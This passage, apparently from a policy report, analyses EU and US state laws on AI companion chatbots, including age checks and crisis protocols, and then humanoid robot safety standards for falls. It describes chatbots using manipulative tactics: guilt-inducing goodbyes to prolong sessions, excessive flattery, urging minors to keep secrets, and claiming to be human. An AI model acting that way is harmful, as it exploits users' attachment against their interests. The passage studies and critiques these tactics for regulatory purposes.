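Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal includes an off switch for addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The goodnight example supports this criticism, because the man would have to look for a setting that stops his companion from asking him to stay, and by then he may not want to look for it.

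Domínguez de Olazábal works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, which had asked for more. Its 2026 position paper, *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model*, calls for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. It also proposes that a design be presumed unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. A presumption that companies could rebut is probably the better answer to the causation problem, because a company would have to produce the user data that the authority cannot see, but could still prove that its design is harmless.

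A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, deals with minors. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

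### Duties of loyalty and care

The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose regulating the relationship between a company and its users instead of the messages it sends them. Companies would owe a duty of loyalty to people who trust them with personal data, and could not use that trust against those people's interests. A regulator could then act on an internal document showing that a company chose the guilty goodbye because it lengthened sessions, without having to prove that anybody became depressed.

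The law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a related proposal in 2019. They argued that an American company that earns money from attention may be unable to serve its users loyally, because its directors also owe duties to its shareholders. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) similarly traces manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement.

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) therefore proposes restricting advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. The paper responds to OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to introduce advertising on ChatGPT's free tier. The restriction would remove one reason for companies to prolong conversations, but they also profit from users' attachment through subscriptions. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, attached users protested and the company restored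 it within days.

Goutbeek also proposes a duty of care for AI in emotionally sensitive contexts and independent assessments modelled on European car safety ratings. A duty of care is easier to define than loyalty because courts already judge whether companies took reasonable precautions, but it again requires showing a foreseeable risk of harm. The assessments could help show that risk. Testers could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, extend it to every major app, and publish the replies. In *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Goutbeek prefers clear prohibitions to principles and names companions funded by addictive advertising models as a candidate for a ban.

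### Persuasion and adults' choices

All of these proposals need a way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. The European Commission says persuasion is open about its aims, may appeal to emotions as well as reason, and leaves people able to decide freely. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. The goodnight plea fits each description only in part, because the man can read every word of it but probably does not know whether the company chose those words because they work.

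A friend who says "don't go yet" breaks no law, and companies may fairly ask why a chatbot should be treated differently. One answer is that the friend will actually miss the person and has not tested the wording on a million other people. This supports a rule against optimising a chatbot's goodbyes to keep users talking longer, but not a ban on every affectionate reply, since users will reasonably want some of them.

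Adults may also choose to have a relationship with a chatbot, and many report that it comforts them. Respect for that choice is a good reason to keep warm or romantic companions legal for adults. A regulator that removes a companion's personality to protect users could cause them the kind of distress that Replika's users reported when the app lost its erotic role-play.

But choosing a companion doesn't mean choosing each of its tactics. Goutbeek notes that many people who come to rely on AI as a friend or partner first used it for practical tasks and never set out to find one. An opt-in setting would suit both groups, since adults who enjoy a clingy character could switch it on and nobody else would receive the pleas. Perhaps few would switch it on, because pleading made people in De Freitas and colleagues' research more inclined to quit the app.

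## Laws written for companion chatbots

In November 2025 New York became the first US state to regulate companion chatbots, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). California's law followed in January 2026, and laws in Washington and Oregon take effect in January 2027.

These laws avoid much of the difficulty of proving manipulation. New York's attorney general can enforce the state's law by showing that a product meets the definition of an AI companion and that the company offering it left out a required notice or safeguard. The attorney general does not have to show that the chatbot changed anyone's behaviour. Disputes will therefore tend to be about which products the laws cover and, in most states, whether the company knew that a user was a child.

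### Four statutes compared

Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* sets out the provisions of the three West Coast laws and New York's 2025 law side by side in a table.

| | New York (2025) | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Definition | Designed to simulate a relationship through three listed behaviours | Capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Able to sustain a relationship | Nearly the same as New York |
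| Exempt work tools | Those "primarily designed and marketed" for such work | Those used only for such work | Those used only for such work, unless they build emotional relationships | Those that operate solely for such work |
| Test for extra duties to minors | No extra duties | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows, or chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows or has reason to believe |
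| Notice to all users that it is AI | At the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would think it human |
| Notice to minors | Same as adults | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | At the start and every hour | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| Crisis protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes, including eating disorders | Yes, with further intervention if distress continues |
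| Limits on emotional tactics with minors | None | None | Long list | Shorter list |
| Reporting | None | Annual report to a state office from July 2027 | Protocol and number of referrals published online | Annual public report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation | State consumer protection law, including private suits | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |

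### Definitions and exemptions

Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The statute joins these behaviours with "and", so a chatbot that flirts with users but never asks unprompted questions about their feelings may not qualify.

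The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that tutoring systems and general-purpose chatbots could meet this definition, and Washington's similar one, even if companionship is not their main function.

The exemptions matter most for general assistants such as ChatGPT. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT, because people do not use it "only" for productivity or technical help. They find New York's law unclear, because it exempts any tool that its maker "primarily designed and marketed" for those uses. They want the doubt resolved in favour of coverage, since many of the most serious reported harms involved general-purpose chatbots. New York's wording also lets a company influence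 its legal status through its advertising, a weakness it shares with the EU's intended-purpose test.

### Crisis protocols and reports

All four laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires "reasonable efforts", while California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Washington's law also covers eating disorders, so the software must distinguish a user who is starving herself from one with a question about nutrition.

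Oregon also requires "additional intervention" if a user remains in distress after a referral, but does not define the term, so one company might offer a second hotline number while another might call the police. FPF compares Oregon's requirement with a Virginia bill, never enacted, that would have required companies to try to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases.

The reports will be difficult to interpret. California will publish how many crisis referrals each operator made in a year. If one operator reports 20,000 referrals and another 2,000, the first may have ten times as many users, more distressed users or better detection software. User numbers would help to separate these explanations, but the statute limits reports to a list of information that doesn't include them.

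### Limits on emotional tactics

California's SB 243 restricts sexual content for minors but does not regulate a chatbot's emotional tactics. Oregon and Washington go further by requiring operators to take reasonable measures against such tactics. Both laws cover chatbots that simulate loneliness or distress when a minor tries to end a conversation. Washington's law also covers excessive praise meant to prolong use, encouragement to keep secrets from parents, and requests for purchases to maintain the relationship.

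These rules only partly match the experimental evidence. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the most effective reply hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Oregon's rule against arousing guilt or sympathy would probably not cover this reply, which works through curiosity, but Washington's rule against discouraging breaks might.

FPF warns that terms such as "excessive praise" are subjective. It also warns that nobody has defined "trusted adult", although Washington prohibits chatbots from encouraging minors to withhold information from one. A child with a violent parent may have good reason to keep a conversation private.

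### Who may sue

Morrison Foerster finds that only the attorney general can enforce New York's law. Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue for damages under both the New York and California laws, but they seem to be wrong about New York.

In California and Oregon, injured users can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a company omitted the break reminder from 40 long sessions and a court counted each omission separately, the minimum would be $40,000. But the user must first show that the violation caused an injury, and causation would again be difficult to prove if, for example, the claim were that a teenager became depressed because a reminder did not appear.

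Washington treats a violation of its companion chatbot law as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act. Private claims under that act require an injury to "business or property", so a family could perhaps recover money spent on a manipulative app but not compensation for a child's depression.

### A 15-year-old without an account

A 15-year-old girl opens a general-purpose AI assistant in her browser every night without logging in. She asks for help with homework and then talks for an hour about how lonely she is.

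New York's 2025 law may not apply, because the assistant doesn't retain information about the user after she closes the browser, and the company can argue that it designed and marketed the product mainly for research and productivity. If the law does apply, she will receive the notices and be covered by the crisis protocol, whatever her age.

California's SB 243 probably covers the assistant, although the company could argue that the logged-out version cannot sustain a relationship. The law's crisis protocol applies to every user, so the assistant would have to refer her to a hotline if she mentioned suicide. The reminders to take a break and the limits on sexual content apply only if the company knows she is a minor. Even if she typed "I'm 15," the company might not legally know her age, because the statute does not define knowledge and an employee might never read the message.

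In Washington, she would receive the general notice at the start of each conversation. The hourly notices and the ban on manipulative tactics probably wouldn't apply, because a general assistant is not obviously "directed to minors" and the company doesn't know her age.

Oregon's age test is the most likely to help her, because questions about ninth-grade homework could give the company "reason to believe" that she is a minor. But Oregon's definition, like New York's, requires memory of earlier interactions, so the law may not cover the assistant at all.

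### The second laws in New York and California

New York has since closed most of these gaps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law bars twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, claims to have human emotions, sexually explicit content and encouragement of secrecy, but it does not bar minors from using companion chatbots.

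The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. It exempts a tool for research or technical help only if the tool cannot respond on other topics, so it covers a general assistant regardless of how its maker advertises it.

The age test also differs. An operator may provide the twelve features only if it has checked the user's age and does not know the user to be a minor. A user's claim to be an adult does not count as a check. The girl without an account would therefore receive the restricted version, and so would a 50-year-old who had not completed a check. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

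Read literally, the restrictions apply to much more than companionship. An assistant could not play Napoleon for a 15-year-old's history lesson, because it must not suggest that it is a real or fictional human character. A tutoring chatbot that learned in one session that a pupil was dyslexic could not use that fact in the next, because the law bars using personal information from earlier sessions. There is little evidence that such memory is harmful. Gluck told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue rules, and sensible ones could settle cases like these.

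California focused more on companies' internal processes. Senate Bill 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the bill imposes time limits for minors and requires safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Levy adds that companies must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to independent audits.

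The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses the version of the bill that legislators considered in July. By default, that version limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and switched off memory between conversations unless a parent consented. It also barred responses so "excessively sycophantic" that they were likely to impair a child's choices substantially, a narrower rule than New York's ban on flattery. Parents would receive an alert within 12 hours, but only if their account was linked to the child's, so the alerts would not help a child who never logs in.

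MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported twelve states with companion chatbot laws in June but named only eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The safest count is therefore at least eleven. Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature at the time, and Arizona's governor had just vetoed one.

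### Lobbying over the exemptions

Companies have concentrated on the provisions that decide whether a child without an account is protected. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026. All resembled Oregon's law but were narrower in similar ways. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded popular products from Meta and Google. The bills also restricted private lawsuits, and some left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.

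Their age tests were narrower too. Arizona's bill protected only "an account holder who is a minor", so it would have explicitly excluded the girl. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such provisions a "technical loophole".

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Transformer infers from the similar wording that somebody coordinated the bills, which is plausible but not proved. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted.

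The Chamber of Progress objects to Hawaii's age test for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that even a "reasonable certainty" standard could push companies to verify ages or collect more data on users' behaviour. This is a serious objection to any rule that makes companies guess who is a child, but a weaker argument for limiting protection to account holders, because a company can apply the same safeguards to everyone without identifying anyone.

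The exemption for chatbots within other services is harder to defend, because a companion chatbot is still a companion when it is part of a social network. There is a case for exempting a recipe finder in a grocery app, but New York's second law does so based on whether the chatbot can discuss anything else.

Industry positions on these laws have varied. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes intense lobbying over SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of specified harms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. OpenAI then worked with Common Sense Media, the campaign group that had sponsored AB 1064, on a ballot measure that they later abandoned. OpenAI went on to support SB 1119.

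The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed SB 1119 unless legislators removed duties it considered too prescriptive. American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. That may partly explain why OpenAI supported the bill, since a company of its size can afford annual audits more easily than a new competitor can. In New York, the trade association CCIA (2026) asked Hochul to veto Senate Bill 9051 and warned that state rules on digital services can affect its members nationwide.

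### Whether AI notices change anything

These laws most commonly require notices, and the EU relies on them too. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required that people who interact directly with an AI system be told that it is one, at the latest at the first interaction. No notice is required if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A company that advertises an "AI girlfriend" could plausibly claim this exception. The Act also does not require companies to repeat the notice, however long the relationship lasts.

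Repeated notices are based on the theory that people become attached because they forget they are talking to software, which Fraser and colleagues find only partly convincing. In the psychological research they review, users react emotionally to chatbots while fully aware that they are not human, and some deliberately set that knowledge aside to enjoy the conversation. Similarly, participants in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues had signed up to talk to an AI and still grew attached to the warmer versions.

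The timing of the notices is another weakness. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes every night spends 45 hours a month with it, but in California and Oregon might never see a reminder to take a break because no session reaches three hours. FPF also points out that California's law does not define a "continuing" interaction, so a short pause might restart the three-hour count. In New York, the user would see a notice each night, since New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires one at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day. In Washington, a minor would see two a night, or about 60 a month, and would probably soon stop reading them.

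No large trial seems to have tested the notices these laws require. A trial should also look for harm, because someone confiding something painful could be hurt by a blunt reminder that they are not talking to a human.

Fraser and colleagues still consider notices worthwhile because they cost little and may help some users. Notices most clearly benefit people who would otherwise be deceived. For them, the hourly notice probably matters less than Washington's requirement that operators take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, because a chatbot can undo any notice by insisting it is a real person.

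### Age checks

A company can ask users their age, estimate it from their face or behaviour, or require an identity document. Users can easily lie when asked, and requiring documents is intrusive, so many companies prefer estimates. OpenAI, for example, predicts users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and lets adults verify their age if it wrongly classes them as minors.

Even fairly accurate age-estimation software makes many mistakes when an assistant has millions of users. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 100,000 minors and restrict 450,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone it flagged. Reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

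People also avoid age checks. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in US states that had begun requiring age checks on pornography sites. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a rival that did not comply rose by about half and searches for software that hides a user's location rose by about a quarter. The study could not separate teenagers from adults who disliked the checks, and people may behave differently with chatbots. Still, the results are a reason to expect some teenagers would respond to age checks by moving from a well-known assistant to a less careful one.

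Bagchi told Transformer that a company cannot verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". New York tries to limit the intrusion by requiring operators to offer more than one way to verify age. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must also generally delete the information immediately after the check. The rules reduce what a thief could steal, but adults must still prove their age before an assistant can, for instance, remember their personal troubles from one day to the next.

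A 2025 California law, described in Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores*, instead has parents enter a child's age on the device, and no photo ID is required. The operating system or app store then gives apps an age range. Google, Meta and OpenAI supported the law. This method collects less data than having every company scan users' faces, but it depends on parents entering the right age and may not reach a teenager who uses a website on a borrowed laptop.

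### Australia and China

Australia regulates what a chatbot can produce. Its code, which covers a wide range of internet services, applies to AI that could generate restricted material such as pornography, instructions for violence or content that encourages self-harm. High-risk services must check users' ages, while medium-risk services can either check ages or reduce the risk of such output. Industry drafted the code, but the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, approves and enforces it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million.

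The code also covers more of the supply chain than American laws do. Platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, must require their customers to comply with the code and must handle complaints. This could help regulate small companion apps that are built on downloaded models and whose makers may be hard to find.

Fraser and colleagues consider the code a promising template because it combines industry's technical knowledge with real penalties, but they criticise its lack of measures against harmful relationships. A companion chatbot that never produced sexual or violent material could plead with a 15-year-old every night without triggering the code's main safeguards.

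China regulates the emotional relationship between users and chatbots. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft prohibited providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave a conversation, and a human to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. The final measures, issued in April 2026 and in force since 15 July, also bar providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

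The human takeover goes well beyond an American crisis referral, but it requires the company to monitor intimate conversations and be able to pass them to its staff. Where the state has extensive access to companies' data, this could expose users to harms worse than embarrassment. An American legislature could adopt the rule on leaving conversations without the monitoring.

### Congress and the override of state laws

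Congress has not passed a companion chatbot law. The most restrictive of the main proposals is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for every user and a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. FPF also lists Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act and the SAFE Bots Act, part of a wider House package called the KIDS Act. In late October 2026, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

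A federal law appeals to companies that operate nationally mainly because it could replace the state ones. President Donald Trump has tried to discourage state regulation without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from some states. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that the order does not pre-empt state laws the way an act of Congress can. The order also proposed that a future federal law leave state child-safety protections in place, so laws that protect minors who use companion chatbots are less exposed than most state AI laws.

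That protection may depend on how Congress words the law. Tech Oversight Project's *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record* criticizes a bill that would override state rules on "model development". It argues that companies could use the bill's broad definition to challenge chatbot safety rules. The worry is reasonable for some rules. Chatbots learn to flatter partly during training, so a company could describe a ban on flattery as a rule about development. It would be much harder to describe a requirement to show an on-screen notice that way.

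### Bans, age checks and broader duties

Free speech is the main constitutional objection to the stricter laws. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, partly because the state may keep sexual material from minors. States can probably rely on the Texas ruling to restrict sexual chatbots, but it gives them less support for restricting flattery or expressions of affection, which are not obscene. Courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. FPF thinks Oregon's limits on simulated emotional dependence may raise First Amendment concerns, and New York's ban on outputs framed as a chatbot's personal opinions looks even more vulnerable.

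*Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the US consumer group Public Knowledge, also raises practical objections, warning that some liability proposals are likely to create new problems. A company facing large penalties might end every conversation about sadness with a hotline number. Alerts to parents may save a suicidal teenager but discourage another from confiding in anything, especially if the parent is the problem. A complete ban would also remove whatever comfort young users get from companions.

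Supporters of broader duties reply that weak laws also have drawbacks. The privacy group EPIC said the vetoed AB 1064 contained "more substantial limits on chatbots" than SB 243. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that the six state bills would be "cementing the status quo" because legislators would believe they had fixed the problem.

Fraser and colleagues argue that lists of prohibited outputs will always miss some of the harm, since dependence develops over many conversations that each look harmless. They propose a general duty of care, which would require companies to respond to risks that legislators had not listed. The duty would also cover lonely adults, for whom most of the state laws require only a notice and a hotline number. But companies would know less in advance about what they had to do, and a regulator or court would still have to decide what reasonable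 care means for a companion chatbot.

Some protections do not require this choice between bans and open-ended duties. Oregon and Washington already prohibit guilt-inducing replies when a minor says goodbye. If a state extended that rule to all users, companies could protect the girl who has no account without having to learn her age. The best experiments on such replies also used adults.

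## Robot safety standards and machines that fall when switched off

A robot can injure someone by moving, so engineers wrote safety standards for robots long before legislators took an interest in chatbots. Manufacturers generally follow these standards voluntarily, although customers and regulators often expect them to. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes many of the standards. They work well for an arm bolted to a factory floor, largely because cutting its power makes it harmless, but a humanoid robot that walks on two legs falls over when its power is cut.

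### From a list of hazards to a safe state

The manufacturer starts by listing everything about the robot that could hurt someone, such as a gripper that could crush a finger. For each hazard, it estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. ISO 12100, the basic safety standard for machinery, sets an order of preference for reducing the risk. The best option is to change the design, for example by using a weaker motor. If that is not enough, the manufacturer adds protection, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm. Warnings and training deal only with the risk that remains.

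A sensor that detects a person and stops a robot's arm performs a safety function, and the manufacturer has to show that it rarely fails. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, explains that the most critical safety functions of industrial robots typically need "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night could have up to 88 such failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a broken sensor can cause harm only if a person comes close to the robot before someone repairs the sensor.

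A safety function also needs a safe state, the condition a machine enters after a fault so that it no longer endangers anyone. A fixed arm is normally safe when it has stopped, its brakes are on and its power is off. This is useful because cutting the power requires no software and no knowledge of what went wrong.

### Fences, distance and force

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires companies to protect people around what it calls a robot cell. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* notes that a cell need not have a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can do the same job. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes how the 2025 revision also added requirements for robots that work alongside people. These were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

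Each method of protection depends on a different assumption about where people are. A fence relies on nobody being inside while the robot moves, so a switch on the gate stops the robot if someone enters.

Speed and separation monitoring lets people approach a robot, but depends on the robot detecting them and stopping before they reach it. If a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm also moves 0.3 metres towards them before stopping, the person must be at least 1.1 metres away when that half second begins, plus a margin for sensor error.

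Power and force limiting is designed for robots that are expected to touch people, and it keeps the contact below the level that starts to hurt. Prather and Keller stress that these limits are for a worker who deliberately shares a task with a robot arm. The limits generally don't cover random contact with bystanders. They are also meant for a robot on a stable base, which will not topple onto the worker when it stops.

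### What a falling humanoid can do

A two-legged humanoid robot has to correct its balance constantly. If it loses power, its joints may go limp, causing it to collapse. Locking the joints does not solve the problem, because a robot that freezes in the middle of a step is already off balance. Prather and Keller write that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable.

The energy of a fall is easy to estimate. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor has potential energy of

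60 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 470 joules.

A 5 kg weight dropped from 9.6 metres, about the height of a third-floor window, releases the same amount of energy as the falling humanoid in this example. The example is not extreme, since the average humanoid in the study group's data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg.

A person underneath would not absorb all of this energy, because the robot's centre of mass ends up slightly above the floor, its joints absorb some of it and much of its body may miss the person. A robot that folds at the knees also lands more gently than one that topples rigidly. But there is little time to get out of the way. A rigid robot 1.6 metres tall, leaning five degrees, reaches the floor in just over a second, and its head lands at nearly 25 km/h. A healthy adult might step aside, but a toddler or someone lying in bed could not.

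Better design can reduce the danger. Halving a robot's mass while keeping its height the same halves the energy released when it falls. Lighter robots can generally lift less, however, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to limit how much weight they cut. A soft covering also helps by spreading the force, but Prather and Keller report that the humanoids they surveyed have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic, except those made by 1X and Clone.

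The usual protective methods are hard to adapt. Prather and Keller illustrate one way to adapt distance monitoring, using a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. The robot would stop taking steps when someone approached the zone. For an average humanoid, that radius plus the 0.8 metres a person walks in half a second gives a clearance of about 2.4 metres. A warehouse could be laid out to allow this, but a hallway in a flat is often only about a metre wide. They also write that nobody knows the right force limits for a humanoid.

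Rating safety by failures per hour does not fit humanoids well either, because one with no broken parts can still fall if someone bumps into it or the floor is wet. Prather and Keller therefore recommend borrowing from the safety engineering of self-driving cars, which also examines situations that a fully working system handles badly.

### Sitting down before switching off

A humanoid could sit or kneel before it cuts its power. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that watches for people. It responds to them by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the company, quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. If sitting lowers a 60 kg robot's centre of mass from 0.8 to 0.4 metres, a later fall releases about 235 joules instead of 470. If the seated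 position is well chosen, the robot may not fall at all when the power goes off.

A robot that is working properly can sit down to make itself safe when a person approaches. Sitting is much less dependable when the robot is faulty, because it is a complicated movement that needs power, motors and balance control. The study group's report gives an example scale of possible responses to a fault or an emergency stop, and most of the more protective ones need more of the robot to be working.

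| Level | Response | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power at once | Nothing |
| 1 | Applies the brakes | Brakes |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is nearby | Power, motors and basic control |
| 3 | Observes its surroundings, then plans and moves to a safe state | Power, motors, sensors, planning and balance control |
| 4 | Always moves so that a collapse would not endanger anyone | Nothing at the moment of failure, but sensors and planning beforehand |

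A variant of level 3 keeps enough reserve power in the joints to finish the movement after the main supply fails. Level 4 is the most attractive response because the robot does the difficult work before anything breaks, but in a crowded room it may have no safe direction to fall.

If the balance controller fails, the robot needs a second controller to sit down. Suppose the balance controller fails once every 10,000 hours and an independent second controller seats the robot safely 99 times out of 100. The robot would then fall uncontrolled once per million hours, which seems similar to the reliability expected of industrial safety functions. But the real rate would be higher, because a broken knee or an oily floor could prevent both controllers from seating the robot safely.

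Prather and Keller mention airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas, as protection that does not depend on the robot's balance. A gantry may be practical above a factory workstation, but few people would want one at home.

Prather and Keller report that most safety standards prohibit a machine from creating new hazards while it stops. But a humanoid may have to take another step or swing its arms to stay upright as it stops, and could hit someone who would have been safe next to a fixed robot arm.

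### Four standards and the space between them

Four ISO standards come closest to covering walking robots.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status | Main gap for walking humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their cells | Revised in 2025 | Risks from moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | 2023 edition | Excludes robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, widened to service robots in the revision | 2014 edition in force, revision awaiting approval | Excludes industrial use and has no suitable balance test |
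| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft | Excludes homes and other non-industrial settings |

*ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British standards body BSI of the proposal for the last of these, gives the gaps in the other three as the reason for it. ISO lists the draft at stage 30.20, meaning the responsible committee is reviewing it. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would mean publication in about mid-2028.

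Delays are quite possible. The revision of ISO 13482 reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, according to *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). More than a year later, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished. The article also notes that new EU machinery rules will apply from January 2027, so probably well before ISO 25785-1 is ready.

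The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers robots in industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would cover a humanoid in a closed warehouse, but not the same model stocking shelves in an open supermarket or folding laundry in a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid steered entirely by a remote worker, even in a factory. A second part, on how to install the robots safely in a workplace, is to follow.

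For homes, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers care robots in homes but excludes toys, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h (ISO, 2014). It requires manufacturers to minimise instability, but Prather and Keller find that it refers to wheelchair standards for this. A wheelchair stays upright without power, so those standards are of little use for a robot that needs power to balance.

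The revised edition may not help much with this. ISO says the new edition takes account of physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety. But IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the update sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and includes no means of enforcement. The complaint about enforcement is slightly unfair, because ISO has no power to enforce its standards. The lack of limits and tests is more serious, because a manufacturer could carefully assess the risk of a fall and still not know how much risk is acceptable.

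Two other documents could narrow the gap. ISO 25874, a working draft on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, is at an earlier stage than ISO 25785-1. The American standard R15.08 does not exclude legged robots from its requirements for industrial mobile robots, but Prather and Keller point out that it considers instability only from a load that is too heavy or too far from the robot's base.

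China is producing humanoid standards faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator approved six in October 2026 or shortly before, including one on how robots perceive their environment. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government draft that aims for at least 100 by 2028, including standards on safety. Whether any of these standards limits the harm from a fall matters more than how many there are.

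### How to test a robot's balance

Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the IEEE study group examined these gaps for 18 months, and The Robot Report puts the group's membership at more than 60. The group concluded that stability is the main barrier to using humanoids near people, because manufacturers have no agreed way to prove that a robot balances well enough. Each company has to make its own case, and customers may struggle to compare one company's case with another's.

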